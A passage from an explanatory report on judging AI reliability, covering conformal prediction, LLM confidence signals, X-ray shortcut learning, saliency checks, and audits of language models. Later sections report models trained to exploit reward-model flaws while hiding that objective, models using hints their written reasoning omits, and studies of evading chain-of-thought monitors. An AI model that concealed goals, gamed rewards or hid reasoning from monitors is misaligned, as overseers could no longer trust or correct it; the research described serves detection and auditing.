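4. Put every label with a score of 0.80 or less into the set. Here that means every label with a probability of at least 20%.

If the network gives pneumonia a probability of 95%, the set contains only "pneumonia". If it gives pneumonia 70%, the set also includes "no pneumonia", at 30%, so the radiologist learns that the network cannot rule out either.

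If a new film comes from the same source as the 999 calibration films, so that all 1,000 are interchangeable, its set will contain the correct label with a probability of at least 90%. This is because the score of its correct label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set contains the correct label if that score is no higher than the 900th smallest of the other 999, which happens when its rank is 900 or lower. Without ties, the probability is exactly 90%, and ties can only raise it. For n calibration films and a target of 1 − α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

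The guarantee covers all the sets together, including those that contain both labels, which are always right because they rule nothing out. If half the films get both labels, the network can be wrong on 20% of the others and still meet the 90% target. A radiologist who sees the single label "pneumonia" therefore cannot assume a 90% chance that it is correct.

The 90% is also an average over different kinds of film, because the proof treats the new film as a random draw from the whole mix. If 5% of films are portable, the sets could contain the correct label for only 60% of those and 91.6% of the rest, and the overall figure would still be 90%. The 2021 introduction cites proofs that no method can guarantee the target for every kind of case without assumptions about the data. The hospital can calibrate separately on portable films, but only if it knows that they matter and has enough of them.

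The first step of the proof fails under distribution shift. A film from a different scanner, for example, is not interchangeable with the calibration films. If films from that scanner tend to score higher, the set will miss the correct label more than 10% of the time. Some versions of the method correct for a shift by giving more weight to calibration films that resemble the new ones, but this requires knowing how the mix of films has changed.

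### Unfamiliar inputs

Ideally, the software would detect films unlike anything in its training data and pass them to the radiologist. The network's ordinary confidence is a poor guide because its probabilities must add up to 1 over the labels it knows. Given a photograph of a dog, the pneumonia network must still divide its probability between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and it may be very confident in one of them.

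Low confidence can still help detect unfamiliar inputs, as in work by Hendrycks and Gimpel that Guo and colleagues cite. Another method uses underspecification by training several networks from different starting weights and checking whether they disagree. A third method compares the new film's embedding with those of the training films and flags the film if its embedding is far from all of them.

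All these methods need an alarm threshold. The hospital can use familiar films to measure how many false alarms a threshold produces, but it needs examples of unfamiliar films to measure how many the detector will miss. A detector that easily flags photos of dogs as unfamiliar may still miss films from a new scanner. Embeddings can also miss a property that the network has learned to ignore, as in slice discovery.

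False alarms can also outnumber real ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 films are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of these but also flags 5% of the familiar films. It will raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Even a correct alarm does not mean the network is wrong, since the network may read films from the new scanner correctly. The network can also misread a film that looks entirely familiar, including its metal token.

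### Three signals from a language model

A language model can write the same answer in many ways, so no single number is the obvious measure of its confidence. Researchers mostly use the probabilities of the words it writes, the confidence it states when asked, or the agreement among several of its answers to the same question. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 of these methods for medical consultations: 10 used word probabilities, 4 used stated confidence and 13 used agreement.

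**Token probabilities.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" is a natural measure of the model's confidence in answer B. For longer answers the measure is less clear, because the model may divide its probability among several correct wordings. Later training can also make the probabilities less reliable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards.

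Temperature scaling can correct some of this. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's rescaled token probabilities predicted which of its answers were wrong and, when it had the option, when it would decline to answer. It was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of 77%, although nobody had given it a threshold. But many companies don't let users see token probabilities, so users often have to rely on the other two signals.

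**Stated confidence.** Asking is easy, but the replies can be wildly overconfident on hard questions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. These are some of the results, averaged over runs with a high penalty for wrong answers:

| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE |
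|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.8% | 0.499 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.0% | 0.580 |
| GPT-5 nano | 50.6% | 0.479 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 76.1% | 0.474 |
| Qwen3 Next, with reasoning | 93.5% | 0.816 |

These were 2025 models, many of them small, and most of their answers on this test were wrong, which left plenty of room for overconfidence. The table is therefore not an estimate of their calibration on ordinary questions.

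People seldom ask a chatbot for a percentage, so they depend on hedges such as "I think" or "probably". *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but hedging predicted errors only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). The models did no better when a question left out necessary information, such as which person it was about. They attempted 471 answers to such questions but mentioned the missing information or stated their assumptions in only 27.

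**Agreement.** If a model gives a different birthday each time someone asks, it probably does not know the date. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument by Kalai and colleagues, tests a simple use of this idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether the two answers were consistent. If they were, the first answer stood, and if not, the model abstained. The published scores imply these approximate results:

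| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Abstained, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers and one-seventh of the right ones. The remaining errors include cases in which the model made the same mistake twice, which comparing answers cannot detect. The method also needs at least twice as much computing, plus a step to compare the answers.

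These results come from different models and questions, so they do not show which signal is best. Direct comparisons have not settled this either. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that one earlier study found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated samples, another found token probabilities better for less common questions, and a third found agreement better than stated confidence. The paper shows that the best signal can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers are the same.

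Researchers also combine the signals. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) samples several answers to a question, usually four, chooses the most common one, and averages the confidence stated in the samples that gave it. A training method called CalibSFT reduced the ECE of this combined estimate from 17.62% to 9.67% on familiar kinds of question and from 30.53% to 18.19% on unfamiliar ones. Even after training, the error on unfamiliar questions was slightly higher than the error on familiar questions had been before training.

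### Why a model might guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess because developers train and select them with tests that reward guessing. Their explanation begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not learned. They prove a lower bound on the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, then after pretraining a model should give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time. They argue that a finished product could avoid such errors, for example by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

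Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can only help. A model asked for someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point by naming a random date. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit.

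OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

By accuracy, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5 thinking mini, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5 thinking mini does answer, it is right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

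Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. If a model has a probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. For a target of 75% the penalty is 3 points, and for 90% it is 9. Some school examinations have long used similar penalties. The proposal differs from most earlier tests of language models in telling the model the penalty and in changing the main benchmarks instead of adding a separate test for false statements.

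The later paper tested part of this argument with the consistency check. Under ordinary scoring, the check lowered all four models' accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high leaderboard rank would leave it out. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less telling because the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers there instead of abstaining. The experiment shows that scoring can change which version of a system looks best, but not the larger claim that developers would train more cautious models if the benchmarks changed.

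The paper itself raises the objection that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it has to be. A model that abstains sensibly when the instructions mention a 9-point penalty might still guess when a patient asks about the dose of a drug. Tests without a stated penalty could measure whether a model abstains more often when a mistake would do more harm, though someone would have to decide how harmful each mistake is.

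### Do models respond to the stakes?

In the same experiment, the four models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no consistency check, all of them scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

Wang and colleagues found even less response when they told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. The models almost never abstained, although at a penalty of 100 points a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. The two experiments used different models, questions and instructions, any of which could explain why one found some adjustment and the other hardly any.

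Wang and colleagues then replaced the models' own decisions about whether to answer with a simple rule that withheld any answer if the model's stated confidence was below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 points or more, this raised GPT-5 mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.537 to −0.087. All ten models improved, so their stated confidence contained information that they had not used when deciding whether to answer. But all ten still scored below zero, which means that their stated confidence was too high for even the best rule to make answering worthwhile.

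Developers can also train a model to follow a confidence target given in the prompt. Wu and colleagues tried this earlier by rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones according to the target, but the model behaved the same way whatever the target was. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to a step in the training algorithm. For each question, the algorithm generates a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

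Suppose half the responses in a group are wrong and half are abstentions. The rewards are −1 and 0 with a penalty of 1, and −9 and 0 with a penalty of 9. These two steps turn both pairs into −1 and +1, because the division removes the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the model had little chance to learn what the target meant.

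He and colleagues removed the division. Very large penalties could then have dominated the training, so they gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets without changing the point at which answering becomes better than abstaining. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters this way and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

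The model learned to be more cautious on request, but it fell 9 points short of the highest target. A user who asks such a model for 90% accuracy still has to check how often its answers are right on questions like her own.

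## How can the cause of a failure be established?

A low confidence score can be a sign that the network may have misread a film, but it does not show the radiologist why. A causal explanation can be tested by changing the supposed cause. If the metal token caused the false alarm, erasing or adding it should change the output, while erasing an equally large patch elsewhere should have much less effect.

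Suppose the network misreads 200 films from a second hospital, and erasing a marker corrects 50 of them. The marker helped to cause those 50 errors, but evaluators still have to explain the other 150, and the marker may have contributed to some of these too. If the network can also recognise the hospital by its scanner's contrast setting, either clue might be enough to produce the error, and evaluators would have to remove both to see any change.

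### A marker on an X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied the real network on which the metal-token example is based. They trained it on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUROC for separating X-rays with and without pneumonia was 0.931 on new X-rays from both institutions together, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone, 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone, and 0.815 on X-rays from hospitals in Indiana.

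The network could have done well on the combined test by working out which hospital each film came from, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH films. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film had an AUC of 0.861 on that test. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films.

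To test this hypothesis, the researchers assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. In every set, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, and the researchers varied only how those cases were split between the two institutions. When both institutions had the same rate, the network had an AUC of 0.739 on films from those institutions and 0.732 on the Indiana films. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUCs were 0.899 and 0.641.

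This is strong evidence that unequal pneumonia rates led the networks to use the hospital as a clue, but not that they used the metal token. The heat maps that highlighted the token came from the second network, which only identified the hospital. That network could also identify the hospital without the token, since on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH film were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues did not erase or move any tokens to see whether the pneumonia network's output changed.

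In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) moved the markers on chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect COVID-19 using 408 films of infected patients, collected from publications and websites, and 112,120 uninfected films from the NIH. The networks could use any consistent difference between these sources as a shortcut. On films from other hospitals, they lost half their predictive performance. Simpler networks had the same problem, and so did the original ones when the researchers labelled a film positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease on it.

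Saliency maps often highlighted the laterality markers, which show which side of the body is left or right and which looked different in the two sources. The researchers tested their importance with a swap:

1. They took one film with COVID-19 and one without, and recorded the network's output for each.
2. They exchanged the two films' markers and left the rest of each image unchanged.
3. They ran the network again and measured how far each output had moved.
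4. As a control, they exchanged random patches of the same size 1,000 times.

The log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the uninfected film, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the infected film, dividing the odds by about 280. The published p-values imply that only 4 of the 1,000 random swaps raised the uninfected film's log odds by more, and that none lowered the infected film's by more.

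The swap shows that the markers strongly affected the output for that pair of films, but not how many of the network's errors they caused. Shoulder position was another shortcut. When the researchers moved an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top of the film, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 films, the log odds rose by 6.57. The same difference in position appeared in the films from other hospitals, so DeGrave and colleagues warn that a network can pass a test at a new hospital and still be using a shortcut.

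### How LIME builds an explanation

Saliency maps gave DeGrave and colleagues a hypothesis to test. LIME can also provide one, without access to a model's weights. It greys out different patches in many copies of an image and records the model's output for each copy. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original image and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. It then selects a small number of patches and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which of them are visible.

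The fit minimises the weighted squared error

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where π(z) is the weight of copy z, f(z) is the model's output for it, and g(z′) is the linear model's prediction from the list of visible patches. Suppose the pneumonia network outputs 0.95 for the whole film, 0.30 with the token greyed out, and 0.90 with either lung greyed out. If these effects simply add up, LIME gives the token a weight of 0.65 and each lung a weight of 0.05.

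A LIME explanation is therefore a summary of many small interventions, and it has the same limits. Covering the token with a grey patch is not the same as taking the film without it, and the network may react to the grey. If the effect of one patch depends heavily on another, a linear model may describe neither well. Some causes do not lie in any patch. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro", and a network that relied on a scanner's contrast setting would be another.

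LIME's developers tested its faithfulness on simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any review. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. For other models, its explanations can vary because it chooses the altered copies of the input at random. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) note in *Why do explanations fail?* that methods like this can give two different explanations of the same prediction. Two faithful methods can also disagree because they define a feature's contribution differently.

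Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether LIME helps people spot a shortcut. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It then labelled animals as wolves if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. The researchers showed 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine-learning course, ten of its predictions. Eight were right, but it had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same pictures with LIME explanations, and answered again:

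| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, although some of it may have come from seeing the pictures a second time, since no group saw them twice without explanations. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because nearly half the students had already thought of the snow, and snow is easy to recognise once LIME has highlighted it.

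### Saliency maps that barely depend on the network

People can also find a map convincing when it has little to do with what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first. In the other, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. A map that reflects what the original network learned should change substantially in both tests.

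Gradient maps, the simplest kind, passed. They show how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. GradCAM, which uses one of the network's last layers to highlight broader regions, also passed. Guided Backpropagation failed. It also calculates a gradient, but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the layers, which gives a cleaner picture. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training.

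Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pixels that counted for and against the answer no longer matched the original map. Someone who judged the map by eye could easily have missed this.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images might explain the failures. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, even an untrained network's map may highlight the digit. They designed tasks for which a trained network's map should differ from an untrained one's. In one, each image paired two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label depended only on the first. Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained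 network but both objects for the untrained one, so it passed this version of the test. The plain gradient also passed.

The reply shows that Guided Backpropagation's maps sometimes depend on the network. The method is still unsafe on the original images, because a user would see nearly the same map from a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a model with maps that do not depend on it. Their results also suggest that the tests are too easy to pass, since a map can change with the weights and still give the wrong reason for a prediction.

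### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A hospital buying software usually has no particular shortcut in mind to test for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. They planted a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the training images of one class, then confirmed that the network had learned it by adding it to other images. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if this switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time. A network counted as normal if each of the three shortcuts switched its answer less than 10% of the time.

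Saliency maps could confirm that a network relied on the tag or the stripes when the researchers knew the shortcut and chose images that contained it, but they worked less well for the blur. On images without the shortcut, the maps gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. They also often highlighted the tag when the network did not use it. A radiologist who sees a highlighted token therefore needs to erase it and run the network again.

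The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw saliency maps. Others saw scores from a method called TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on concepts that someone has chosen in advance, or the training images with the most influence on a prediction. A control group saw only predictions. These are the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

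| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warned | Shortcut model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both concept scores and a warning about possible shortcuts rejected the faulty model. The researchers conclude that none of the methods worked for unknown shortcuts. That is fair if the aim is for users to reject a bad model, but the median ratings also suggest a smaller benefit. Without a warning, people who saw saliency maps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point below the normal one, while the control group rated the two the same. The explanations may have raised some doubt, which could be useful if it prompted a proper test.

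*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation on the same scale. But even if explanations of faulty and sound models differ measurably, a user who has only the faulty model has to notice the problem without that comparison.

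Evaluators can also identify possible causes without relying on intuition. DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to make chest X-rays of uninfected patients resemble those of COVID-19 patients, and vice versa. The network made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect, but it also frequently added or removed markers and altered the edges of the image. Carnegie Mellon's tool for poisoned classifiers, described earlier, similarly searched for changes that would alter a classifier's answer.

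Another option is to examine the data before training a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 films in a collection from the others, that property is available as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A network could use such a shortcut, but finding out whether a particular network does use it again requires changing the property and checking the output.

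### Tracing an error to training examples

Developers sometimes want to know which training films caused the network's mistake. The direct way to find out is to remove a film, retrain the network, and see whether the mistake disappears. Doing this for each of 100,000 films would mean training 100,000 networks.

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted for neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), estimate the result without retraining. The method has four steps:

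1. For the misread film, calculate how its loss would change with a small change in each weight. This gives a list of numbers, the gradient g_test.
2. Calculate the same list, g_i, for each training film i.
3. Estimate how the training loss curves around the current weights, which determines how far the weights would move if one film were missing. A matrix H contains this information.
4. Combine them to estimate how much the loss on the misread film would change without film i, and rank the training films by the result.

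With n training films, the estimate is

change in loss ≈ (1/n) · g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_i.

A negative value means that the network would do better on the misread film without film i in its training data. Film i might be mislabelled, for instance, or show both a token and pneumonia.

The formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss and that removing one film would barely move the weights. It also takes a lot of computation. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues had 6,963,081 weights, so H would have about 48 trillion entries, and developers have to approximate it. Basu, Pope and Feizi later published a paper titled *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020).

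Even an accurate ranking of training images by their influence on a prediction does not show which feature of an image mattered. In the 2022 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, when the network relied on a shortcut, the top-ranked training images for a test image with that shortcut were more likely to contain it too. But a user had to know about the shortcut already to choose a suitable test image and recognise what the top-ranked images had in common. The researchers warn that the ranking can otherwise give false confidence, because the influential images tend to belong to the correct class and so look like sensible evidence.

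Removing one film may also change nothing if the network can learn the same shortcut from a thousand others. A better test is to remove or alter the whole group and retrain, ideally several times with different random seeds. Zech and colleagues did something similar when they equalised the pneumonia rates. This test can establish that a pattern in the data caused a behaviour, but not how the trained network produces it.

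### Changing activations

To find out how a network produces an error, researchers can intervene on its activations. A common method is activation patching. For the pneumonia network, it would go as follows:

1. Run the network on a film with the token, and save the activations.
2. Run it on the same film with the token erased, which should give a lower output.
3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite the activations of a few units with the values saved from the first.
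4. Check whether the output rises towards its original level, and compare this with the effect of overwriting other units.

If a small group of units restores most of the output, those units carry information about the token that the rest of the network can use. Researchers can also do the reverse by putting those units' activations from the erased film into the run with the token. If the output falls, the network depended on those units in that run.

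In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a related method on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". Their analysis suggested that the model first activated an internal representation of Texas and then used it to find the capital. When they replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, the swap should not have had this effect.

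A successful swap supports a mechanism only for the inputs the researchers tried. It does not rule out a second route to the same answer, which the network may use when the wording changes. If another part of the network takes over when researchers disable some units, they may wrongly conclude that those units did nothing. A patch can also create a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

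### Blind audits of language models

The researchers in the Dallas experiment chose a question whose answer they understood. A blind audit is harder, because investigators have to find a problem without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic first trained a language model to have an objective and not to reveal it. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's responses during training. The flaws were fictional, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and the model learned about them from documents that the researchers wrote. It even exploited some flaws that the documents described but that it had not been trained to exploit.

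Four teams then had up to three days to investigate. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams searched the training documents, tried deceptive prompts that might expose the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can try to name.

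The result shows that skilled investigators can find a planted objective when they have enough access. Only one team worked in the other condition, so the result is weak evidence about how much access matters. It also cannot separate the value of the weights from that of the data. The training documents openly described the reward models' flaws, so a team that found them had most of what it needed to identify the objective. Developers looking for an accidental shortcut will rarely find a document that describes it. Because all four teams studied the same model, the exercise did not measure how often an audit would wrongly report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

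Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and the success rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations.

A successor from 2026, *AuditBench* by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, lets researchers compare methods on more than one case. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country. The models do not admit to the behaviour when asked. The researchers gave an investigating agent different tools and measured how often it identified the behaviour. Some tools produced useful evidence when tested separately but did not help the agent identify the behaviour. Tools that examined activations sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that needed only the model's replies. The most effective of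 these used other models to write varied prompts.

This does not contradict the 2025 result, since an agent may be worse than a human team at interpreting evidence from activations. *AuditBench* does add to the doubt about planted documents, because agents found behaviours more easily in models that had learned them from documents than in models that had learned them from examples of the behaviour. Success at finding one kind of planted fault is therefore a poor guide to success at finding another, let alone faults that nobody planted.

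### The model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This seems to make diagnosis much easier, because a user can read the steps and look for the mistake when an answer is wrong. Researchers can make a controlled change to the question to test whether those steps include the real cause.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what caused their answers. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned using it. On average, it did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek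 R1. Someone who relied on the reasoning alone would usually have missed the cause.

However, a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that written reasoning is more reliable evidence when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. In their experiments, models had much more difficulty hiding what they were doing on such tasks, though they sometimes succeeded with help. The reasoning is therefore better evidence about calculations and plans that the model had to work through than about influences such as a professor's opinion. Evaluators can test whether the model depended on a step by changing it and letting the model continue. If the step should have been decisive but the answer stays the same, the model probably did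 not depend on it.

Reasoning can help an evaluator even if it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) measures how well one model can detect or predict particular kinds of behaviour in another by reading its reasoning. This requires less than faithfulness, since a single revealing remark may be enough to catch a model that cheats on a test. The study found that reading the reasoning was generally much more effective than looking only at actions and final answers, and that longer reasoning tended to be easier to monitor.

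Monitorability can change from one model to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that it had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. A reader is therefore more likely to miss something important in Astra's written reasoning, though that reasoning is not necessarily false. Developers who used written reasoning to diagnose an earlier model's failures would have to check how well this works for Astra, by changing suspected causes and comparing the results with what the model wrote.

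## Do explanations help people rely on a model only when it is right?

A developer can spend a week checking whether an explanation is true, but a radiologist has a few minutes for each film and needs an explanation that helps her accept the network's right answers and reject its wrong ones. DARPA's teams seldom measured directly whether explanations help people do this, but several larger experiments outside the programme did.

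### When more acceptance means more mistakes

Suppose a network chooses between several possible diagnoses and is right in 80 cases out of 100. When a radiologist rejects its answer, she makes her own diagnosis and is right half the time. The table compares how she might do with no explanation, with one that mainly makes the network more persuasive, and with one that helps her spot its errors.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answers rejected | Rejected cases she gets right | Correct decisions |
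|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 81 |
| Persuasive explanation | 79 | 18 | 3 | 1.5 | 80.5 |
| Informative explanation | 76 | 6 | 18 | 9 | 85 |

The persuasive explanation leads her to accept seven more answers, three right and four wrong. She would have got 3.5 of those seven cases right by herself on average, so she loses half a correct decision per 100 cases. Accepting another answer helps only if that answer is more likely to be right than she is. With the informative explanation, she accepts as many right answers as before but eight fewer wrong ones, and on average she gets four of those eight cases right by herself.

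### Ratings, agreement and outcomes

Researchers have used questionnaires, agreement rates and decision outcomes to measure the effect of an explanation. In a questionnaire, users report whether they trust the system or find it helpful. An agreement rate is the share of cases in which the user's final answer matches the model's. In the table, the radiologist agrees with the network in 90, 97 and 82 cases, and she agrees least often when her decisions are best. An agreement rate is informative only if researchers report it separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

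For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the model's, and u₂ is the person's final one. If someone values an apartment at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million, the weight is 0.5. This separates people who changed their minds from people who agreed with the model all along, but a high weight is a good thing only if the advice was good.

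Researchers can assess whether people made better decisions by comparing the outcomes with what the person and the model each achieve alone. But a bad outcome doesn't always mean that the user chose badly. If a network is right 95% of the time on films that a radiologist can barely read, she is sensible to follow it, even though she will sometimes be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice was right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following it was a reasonable policy.

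### Explanations compared with a confidence score

In many early experiments, explanations seemed to improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI scored 87.0% without them. Anything that made people accept more of the AI's answers would have raised their accuracy, whether or not it helped them recognise its errors.

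Bansal and colleagues designed a fairer test, in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some participants worked alone, and some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this could be highlighted phrases chosen by LIME, and for the LSAT it was a short written argument for the AI's answer.

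On the beer reviews, participants were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, which researchers call complementary performance. But none of the explanations significantly improved on showing just the AI's answer and confidence.

The overall figures combine two opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's answer tended to improve accuracy when that answer was right. When it was wrong, explanations made people more likely to accept it on two of the three tasks, the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, which lowered their accuracy. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to see, so participants may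 have learned to be sceptical.

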